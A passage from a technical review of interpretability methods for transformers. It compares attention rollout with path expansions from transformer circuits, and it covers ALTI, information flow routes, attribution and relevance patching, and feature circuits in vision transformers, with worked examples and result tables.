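These studies often disagree because they differ in the model, the fill, the cutoff, and the treatment of negative scores all at once. Nishankar and colleagues, for example, took absolute values of all maps before scoring them, so AttnLRP's evidence against a class counted as evidence for it. Scores also depend on the software. Nishankar and colleagues measured an average sensitivity for Grad-CAM on ViT-B/16 of 1.94 with a standard library and 0.27 with their own reimplementation.

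A user therefore has to test the method on their own model and images, and the right test depends on what the map is for. Someone who wants to point an inspector to a defect can compare maps with outlined defects, and should include a fixed central spot as a control. Someone who wants to know what the classifier relied on needs to change the input, by replacing parts of the image in the order the map ranks them and comparing the effect with that of a random order. A few hundred images are enough for this comparison, which should use at least two kinds of fill. A map can beat random order with only one fill, in which case its advantage may come from the fill.

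Two checks that take little computation can rule out a map early. One is to request the map for a clearly different class, and the other is to replace the classifier's weights with random numbers. If the map stays the same, it is class-agnostic and cannot explain why the model chose a class.

RISE can serve as a reference where running the model thousands of times per image is practical, but it needs the same checks. On the product photographs, it did worse than Grad-CAM on all three models that used Grad-CAM, and finer masks did not reliably help. For a single important decision, the most direct check is to cover the highlighted region in several ways and see whether the score moves in the direction the map implies.

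## From heatmaps to circuits inside the model

Covering part of an image tests whether a model needs that part, but not what the model does with it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study this by looking for circuits, small sets of internal components, such as attention heads or neurons, that together carry out a particular computation. Most of this work concerns language models. Some of the field's tools reuse rollout or LRP directly, while others resemble them only because they start from the same equations.

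### Paths through two attention layers

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, studied small language models at the AI company Anthropic. Their models had at most two layers and no feed-forward networks. If one also sets layer normalisation aside and holds the attention weights fixed, the output of such a model is a linear function of its input, and one can multiply it out into a sum of separate paths. For two layers with one head each, the final token vectors are

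$$X + A_1XM_1 + A_2XM_2 + A_2A_1XM_1M_2$$

Here $X$ holds the input vectors, one per row, and $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the heads' attention weights. $M_1$ and $M_2$ are their output-value matrices, each the product of a head's value matrix and its part of the merging matrix. The attention weights determine which tokens a head draws on, and the output-value matrix determines what it copies from them and how it writes the result. The last term represents information that passes through both heads. Elhage and colleagues call it a virtual attention head because it acts like a single head with attention weights $A_2A_1$ and output-value matrix $M_1M_2$.

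Rollout for the same network is

$$(0.5I + 0.5A_2)(0.5I + 0.5A_1) = \tfrac14\,(I + A_1 + A_2 + A_2A_1)$$

These are the same four paths with the same products of attention weights, but rollout leaves out the output-value matrices and gives every path a weight of one quarter.

The two-layer example from the section on rollout shows how much this omits. There, rollout gave token b a score of 0.36 for its contribution to [CLS]. Suppose now that each token's vector has two numbers, that b's vector is (3, 0), and that the classifier uses only the second number of the final [CLS] vector. The attention weights stay the same throughout, with 0.4 from [CLS] to b in the first head and 0.84 through both heads together. What b contributes to the class score depends on what the heads write:

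| What the heads do | Through the first head only | Through both heads | Total from b |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first copies the first number without moving it, the second copies the second number | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The first moves the first number to second place, the second copies the second number | 1.2 | 2.52 | 3.72 |
| As above, but the second head reverses the sign | 1.2 | −2.52 | −1.32 |

The path through the second head alone adds nothing, because b's own second number is zero. So b's rollout score is 0.36 whether b is irrelevant to the class, strong evidence for it or evidence against it.

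The equal weights cause a further problem in deep models. In a 12-layer network, rollout gives paths that pass through at most two attention layers only 79/4096 of the total weight, or about 2%. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, derived a similar sum over paths to study how depth affects attention. They proved that without residual connections and feed-forward networks, attention makes all the token vectors alike extremely fast as layers are added. They concluded that models with residual connections depend heavily on short paths, which together receive little weight in rollout.

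Elhage and colleagues name this paper as the most striking precedent for their path expansion. They also credit Kobayashi and colleagues for the idea of scaling attention weights by the length of the value vectors, which they use in their diagrams. They do not derive the expansion from rollout in their discussion of earlier work, so the shared matrix product is better described as a similar idea than a borrowed one. The same is true of their trick of freezing the attention weights, which Ali and colleagues' later LRP rule also uses.

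### Tokens that steer attention

The framework's best-known finding is the induction head, which continues a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. If a text contains "Dursley", split into "D", "urs" and "ley", and later reads "Mrs D", the model should predict "urs". A head in the first layer attends to the previous token, so it writes into the vector at "urs" that the token before it was "D". At the second "D", a head in the second layer attends to "urs", because the key there indicates that "D" came just before, and copies "urs" into the prediction.

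If each head puts all its attention on one token, rollout gives a quarter each to the second "D", "Mrs", "urs" and the first "D". The mechanism doesn't use "Mrs", which gets its share only because the first head always attends to the previous token. The other three tokens matter, but for different reasons. "urs" supplies the content of the prediction. The first "D" affects only where the second head attends, but rollout treats it as if its content had travelled through both heads to the output.

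Elhage and colleagues call this kind of interaction K-composition, because one head changes the keys that another head uses. To measure how much the virtual heads contributed in their two-layer model, they recorded the attention patterns, ran the model again with these patterns fixed, and limited how many heads information could pass through. Paths through two heads improved the predictions very little. In this model, the product $A_2A_1$ that rollout is designed to capture hardly mattered, and rollout has no term for K-composition, which was the important interaction. Elhage and colleagues suspected that virtual heads matter more in larger models.

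Elhage and colleagues warn that gradient-based attribution can also underestimate the first "D"'s contribution. When the second head puts almost all its attention on one token, softmax is saturated, and a small change in the key barely changes the attention weights. AttnLRP's softmax rule uses the same local slope, so it has the same weakness.

The framework describes its small models exactly, but a ViT also has feed-forward networks, whose nonlinear activation functions make it impossible to multiply out the whole network this way.

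### Measured contributions instead of attention weights

One line of work does descend from rollout, and its papers document each step. In *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022) explain rollout and cite both Chefer papers as extensions of it to images. They object that rollout gives attention and the residual connection equal influence. Their method, ALTI, multiplies across layers as rollout does, but uses measured contributions instead of attention matrices.

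The output of an attention block is a sum of vectors, one from each token. ALTI asks how close each of these vectors $z_j$ is to the sum $y$:

$$c_j = \frac{\max(0,\ \lVert y\rVert_1 - \lVert y - z_j\rVert_1)}{\sum_k \max(0,\ \lVert y\rVert_1 - \lVert y - z_k\rVert_1)}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. If three tokens contribute (3, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 1), the sum is (3, 2) and its size is 5. The three vectors are at distances of 1, 4 and 5 from it, which leaves 4, 1 and 0, so the shares are 0.8, 0.2 and 0. Vector length alone would have ranked the third token above the second, although it mostly pulls away from the result. The residual connection is part of what ALTI measures, so there is no need to assume a fixed weight for it. On text classification and verb agreement, ALTI outperformed gradient methods in tests that removed words or kept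 only the most important ones.

In *Information Flow Routes*, Ferrando and Voita (2024) used these contributions to find circuits. They apply ALTI's single-layer measure without multiplying across layers. Their algorithm starts from the final vector at the position of interest and keeps only the connections whose share exceeds a threshold, such as 0.03. It then repeats this step for each vector at the other end of those connections until it reaches the input. The resulting graph shows which heads and feed-forward networks carried information for one prediction, and between which tokens.

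Ferrando and Voita compared these graphs with circuits that other researchers had found in GPT-2 Small by replacing internal activations. In one task, indirect object identification (IOI), the model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The new method recovered most of the known heads, along with several that were active for nearly every sentence. These general-purpose heads disappeared when Ferrando and Voita subtracted the results for sentences with three different names. The method took 5 seconds for a batch of 50 examples, compared with 8 minutes for an automated search based on replacing activations.

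It also needs no second sentence for comparison, and the choice of that sentence can determine the result. In another task, the model completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. Earlier work used a version whose first year ended in 01 as the neutral comparison, but the heads for "greater than" were just as active there because the model still has to avoid 00. Their importance dropped when 00 replaced 01.

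In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, some heads were important for almost any text, including those that attend to the previous token. Others were specialised, and the most important heads for addition were among the least important for ordinary web text. The first full stop in a text was unusual in that its vector passed through the residual connection almost unchanged in most layers. For later tokens, it played a similar role to the marker at the start of the text. This resembles the attention sinks that produce bright spots in image models.

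The measure's formula limits it in two ways. It never gives a negative share, so it cannot show that a head worked against the answer, and it depends on the final vector without reference to any particular answer. *The Same But Different* (2024), which used the method to compare languages inside a model, reports that the method tends to find more generic components and larger circuits than replacing activations does, and therefore combined the two.

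Information flow routes did less well in a later test. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, ranked all the heads and neurons of Llama-3.1-8B by importance. They scored each ranking by the share of the correct answer's probability that remained when they kept only the top components, minus the share that remained when they removed those components. On factual sentences, information flow routes scored 34, compared with 8 for a random order and 81 for a gradient method. Their own method scored 124, which is possible because removing components that oppose an answer can raise its probability above the original. But ranking heads by the size of their activations scored 93, and on the IOI task it beat their method by 93 to 87. Because such a crude ranking does so well, the test gives only limited evidence about which method explains the model better.

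### Replacing activations, and two ways to estimate the effect

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) lists LRP, including Chefer and colleagues' work, among methods that attribute a prediction to the input, and treats attribution to internal components separately. Voita and colleagues had already used LRP to rank attention heads in 2019. The clearest recent reuse of LRP is relevance patching, which Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues introduced in *RelP* (2025) to find circuits. That work involved people from both attribution and circuits research, including Oliver Eberle, who also worked on Ali and colleagues' LRP rules, and Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the transformer circuits framework.

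RelP estimates the result of activation patching, which is an experiment on the model itself. One runs the model on an original prompt and on a patch prompt that differs in one relevant way, for example with the two names swapped. One then runs the original prompt again, but overwrites the activation of one component $n$ with its value from the patch prompt. If $L$ is a measure of the output, such as the difference between the scores of the two names, the component's effect is

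$$c(n) = L\big(x_{\text{orig}} \mid n \leftarrow n(x_{\text{patch}})\big) - L(x_{\text{orig}})$$

averaged over many pairs of prompts. A large effect means that the component carried information about the difference between the prompts and that the output depended on it. Each component needs its own run of the model, however, so testing the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 Small takes 144 runs per pair, and testing every head separately at every token takes many more.

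Attribution patching, which Nanda proposed, replaces these runs with a gradient:

$$\hat c_{\text{AtP}}(n) = \big(n(x_{\text{patch}}) - n(x_{\text{orig}})\big)^\top\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial n}$$

This takes two forward runs and one backward run to cover all components. It assumes that the slope stays constant between the original activation and its replacement, which is often false in a deep network.

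RelP keeps the formula and replaces the gradient with a coefficient from LRP:

$$\hat c_{\text{RelP}}(n) = \big(n(x_{\text{patch}}) - n(x_{\text{orig}})\big)^\top \rho_n$$

The coefficient $\rho_n$ is the number by which LRP multiplies an activation to get its relevance. The amount of computation is the same as for attribution patching. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used Ali and colleagues' rule for layer normalisation, which treats the standard deviation as a constant, and the basic rule for linear layers. For activation functions such as GELU, they held the ratio of output to input constant. In models whose feed-forward networks multiply two computed quantities, they split the relevance equally between the two quantities. They used no special rule for attention.

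A small example shows why the normalisation rule matters. Suppose a component supplies the first number of the vector (3, 1), and the next step divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries, which is 2.24. The measure $L$ is the first number after this division, 1.34. The patch changes the 3 to −3, so the true effect on $L$ is −2.68. Enlarging the first number also enlarges the divisor, which cancels most of the increase, so the gradient is only 0.045. Multiplying it by the change of −6 gives an estimate of −0.27, a tenth of the true effect. RelP treats the divisor as a constant, so its coefficient is 1/2.24 = 0.447 and its estimate is −2.68.

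The estimate is exact here because (3, 1) and (−3, 1) have the same root mean square. If a patch changed the size of the vector, RelP's estimate would also be wrong. Swapping two names probably changes what a vector represents more than it changes the vector's size, so the prompts in the main experiment may suit this rule particularly well.

In that experiment, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used 100 pairs of IOI prompts and eight language models. They correlated each estimate with the results of activation patching at three places in the network. The residual stream is the running total that the residual connections carry from layer to layer.

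| Model | Feed-forward outputs, gradient | Feed-forward outputs, RelP | Residual stream, gradient | Residual stream, RelP | Attention outputs, gradient | Attention outputs, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 | 0.992 | 0.753 | 0.968 | 0.979 | 0.962 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.551 | 0.993 | 0.671 | 0.884 | 0.961 | 0.982 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 | 0.956 | 0.740 | 0.853 | 0.461 | 0.965 |
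| Pythia-70M | 0.507 | 0.967 | 0.728 | 0.898 | 0.981 | 0.986 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.501 | 0.948 | 0.695 | 0.874 | 0.879 | 0.903 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.717 | 0.981 | 0.684 | 0.922 | 0.933 | 0.965 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 | 0.622 | 0.230 | 0.549 | 0.395 | 0.569 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.910 | 0.952 | 0.391 | 0.769 | 0.942 | 0.956 |

RelP was closer to activation patching than the gradient estimate was in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The exception was attention outputs in GPT-2 Small, where both estimates were very good. The largest difference was for the feed-forward outputs of GPT-2 Large, where the correlation with the true effects was 0.006 for the gradient estimate and 0.956 for RelP. Estimates for attention outputs improved much less in most models, which is unsurprising because RelP uses ordinary gradients there.

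Both estimates were weakest on Qwen2-7B, the largest model in the test. RelP was still clearly better there, but correlations of 0.55 to 0.62 are too low for it to replace the experiment. The smaller Qwen2 model did not have this problem, so size may be the cause, but one large model isn't enough to tell. The test was also limited because all the prompts came from three similar sentence templates.

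This is much stronger evidence than exists for most heatmaps, because it compares LRP with direct interventions on the same components. It also fits Ali and colleagues' finding that the rule for layer normalisation matters most.

### From components to features

Finding an important neuron often explains little, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. A common remedy is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to express a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. A feature, such as "plural subject", tends to have a clearer meaning than a neuron.

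Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used RelP to find circuits of such features in Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters. The task was again to match a verb to its subject, as in "the secretaries near the cars have". They used 300 examples to select the features and 100 others to test them. To measure how much of the behaviour a circuit $C$ accounts for, they replaced everything outside it with average activations and calculated

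$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{L(C) - L(\varnothing)}{L(M) - L(\varnothing)}$$

where $L(M)$ is the result for the full model and $L(\varnothing)$ the result when all its activations are averages. A value of 1 means that the circuit alone performs as well as the full model.

RelP's circuits scored about as well as those from Integrated Gradients, a more accurate method that averages gradients over a series of steps between two inputs. Integrated Gradients took considerably more computation because it used 10 steps here. About 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas roughly 1,500 neurons were needed to explain half of it. However, the features do not reconstruct the activations perfectly, and performance collapsed when Rezaei Jafari and colleagues removed the part of the residual stream that the features had missed. The readable features therefore do not yet fully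 explain the computation.

Jantsch and colleagues also build on LRP. Their method sends the direction that represents a chosen answer backward through the network and handles softmax as AttnLRP does. They compared it with activation patching on all 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B and found a correlation of 0.80, with 14 of the top 20 heads in common. Their method needs no patch prompt, so it can be used when no suitable comparison is known. On passages with questions, it took 129 seconds, compared with 5,371 for activation patching.

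### Circuits in vision transformers

This approach is harder to apply to image models. Many studies of language circuits use sentences of about a dozen tokens, while a ViT has about two hundred, and a graph of every connection between patches would be unreadable. Jiang and colleagues avoided the problem by studying only the bright background spots in attention maps.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) is more ambitious, describing sparse autoencoders for every layer of CLIP, DINOv2 and a ViT trained with labels. The researchers examined about 6,600 features by hand, looking at the images and patches that activated each one most. Early features responded to simple patterns within a patch. One detected L-shaped corners, but only when the corner fell inside a single patch. Later features were more abstract. One in the sixth layer responded to the foreheads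 of many different animals. Some features detected curves at particular angles, and others responded to a fixed row, column or patch regardless of the image. In a blind comparison, people consistently found features easier to interpret than neurons, though features in the middle layers were harder to interpret than early or late ones.

To connect the features into circuits, the study estimates how much feature $u$ in one layer affects the class score $m$ through feature $d$ in the next:

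$$I(u \to d) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\,(u - u')$$

where $u'$ is the feature's median activation over the dataset. This is attribution patching applied to a single connection. The procedure selects the most important features in the last layer, then those in the layer below that affect them most, and so on down. It averages each feature over all patches, which keeps the graph small and brings the computation down to a few seconds per image.

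The table gives the faithfulness of the circuits in percent, averaged over different circuit sizes, on 1,500 ImageNet photographs.

| Circuit | ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random features | 30.2 | 27.5 | 27.0 |
| Features selected by their total effect | 64.9 | 58.9 | 50.7 |
| Features selected by their connections | 74.2 | 64.1 | 52.2 |
| The same, with corrected gradients | 94.1 | 85.1 | 82.3 |
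| Neurons, with both improvements | 61.4 | 42.8 | 32.4 |

The largest improvement after the change from neurons to features comes from correcting the gradients. Plain gradients in ViTs are noisy, so LibraGrad removes or rescales some of the routes they take backward through the network. Achtibat and colleagues faced the same noise when they applied LRP to ViTs, and used the γ-rule to counter it. Circuit research on images therefore still depends on the quality of its attribution method, even though it produces a graph of features instead of a heatmap.

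Other measures in the study are less informative. Removing the selected features from the ViT eliminated 99.6% of its performance on the study's scale, but removing random features eliminated 78.1%. In a more demanding test, switching off the circuit's features in one layer reduced the activation of its features in later layers by 54.5% on average, compared with 35.6% for random circuits. The graph therefore captures real connections, though less clearly than the faithfulness scores suggest.

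If a classifier recognises boats by the water around them, a heatmap can at best highlight the water. A feature circuit could show whether the model responds to the water's colour, its ripples or the horizon line, and which later features combine these cues with the shape of a hull. Researchers could then switch off the ripple feature and check whether the prediction changes. The study used its circuits in a similar way, to find and reduce ImageNet classifiers' reliance on misleading cues.

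Averaging over the patches removes information about where in the photograph a feature was active, so the circuit doesn't show it. The circuit also follows features only from one layer's residual stream to the next, so it doesn't show which attention heads moved the information between patches. Recovering the location requires mapping each feature's activation back onto the patches, which produces a heatmap for each feature instead of one for the whole prediction.
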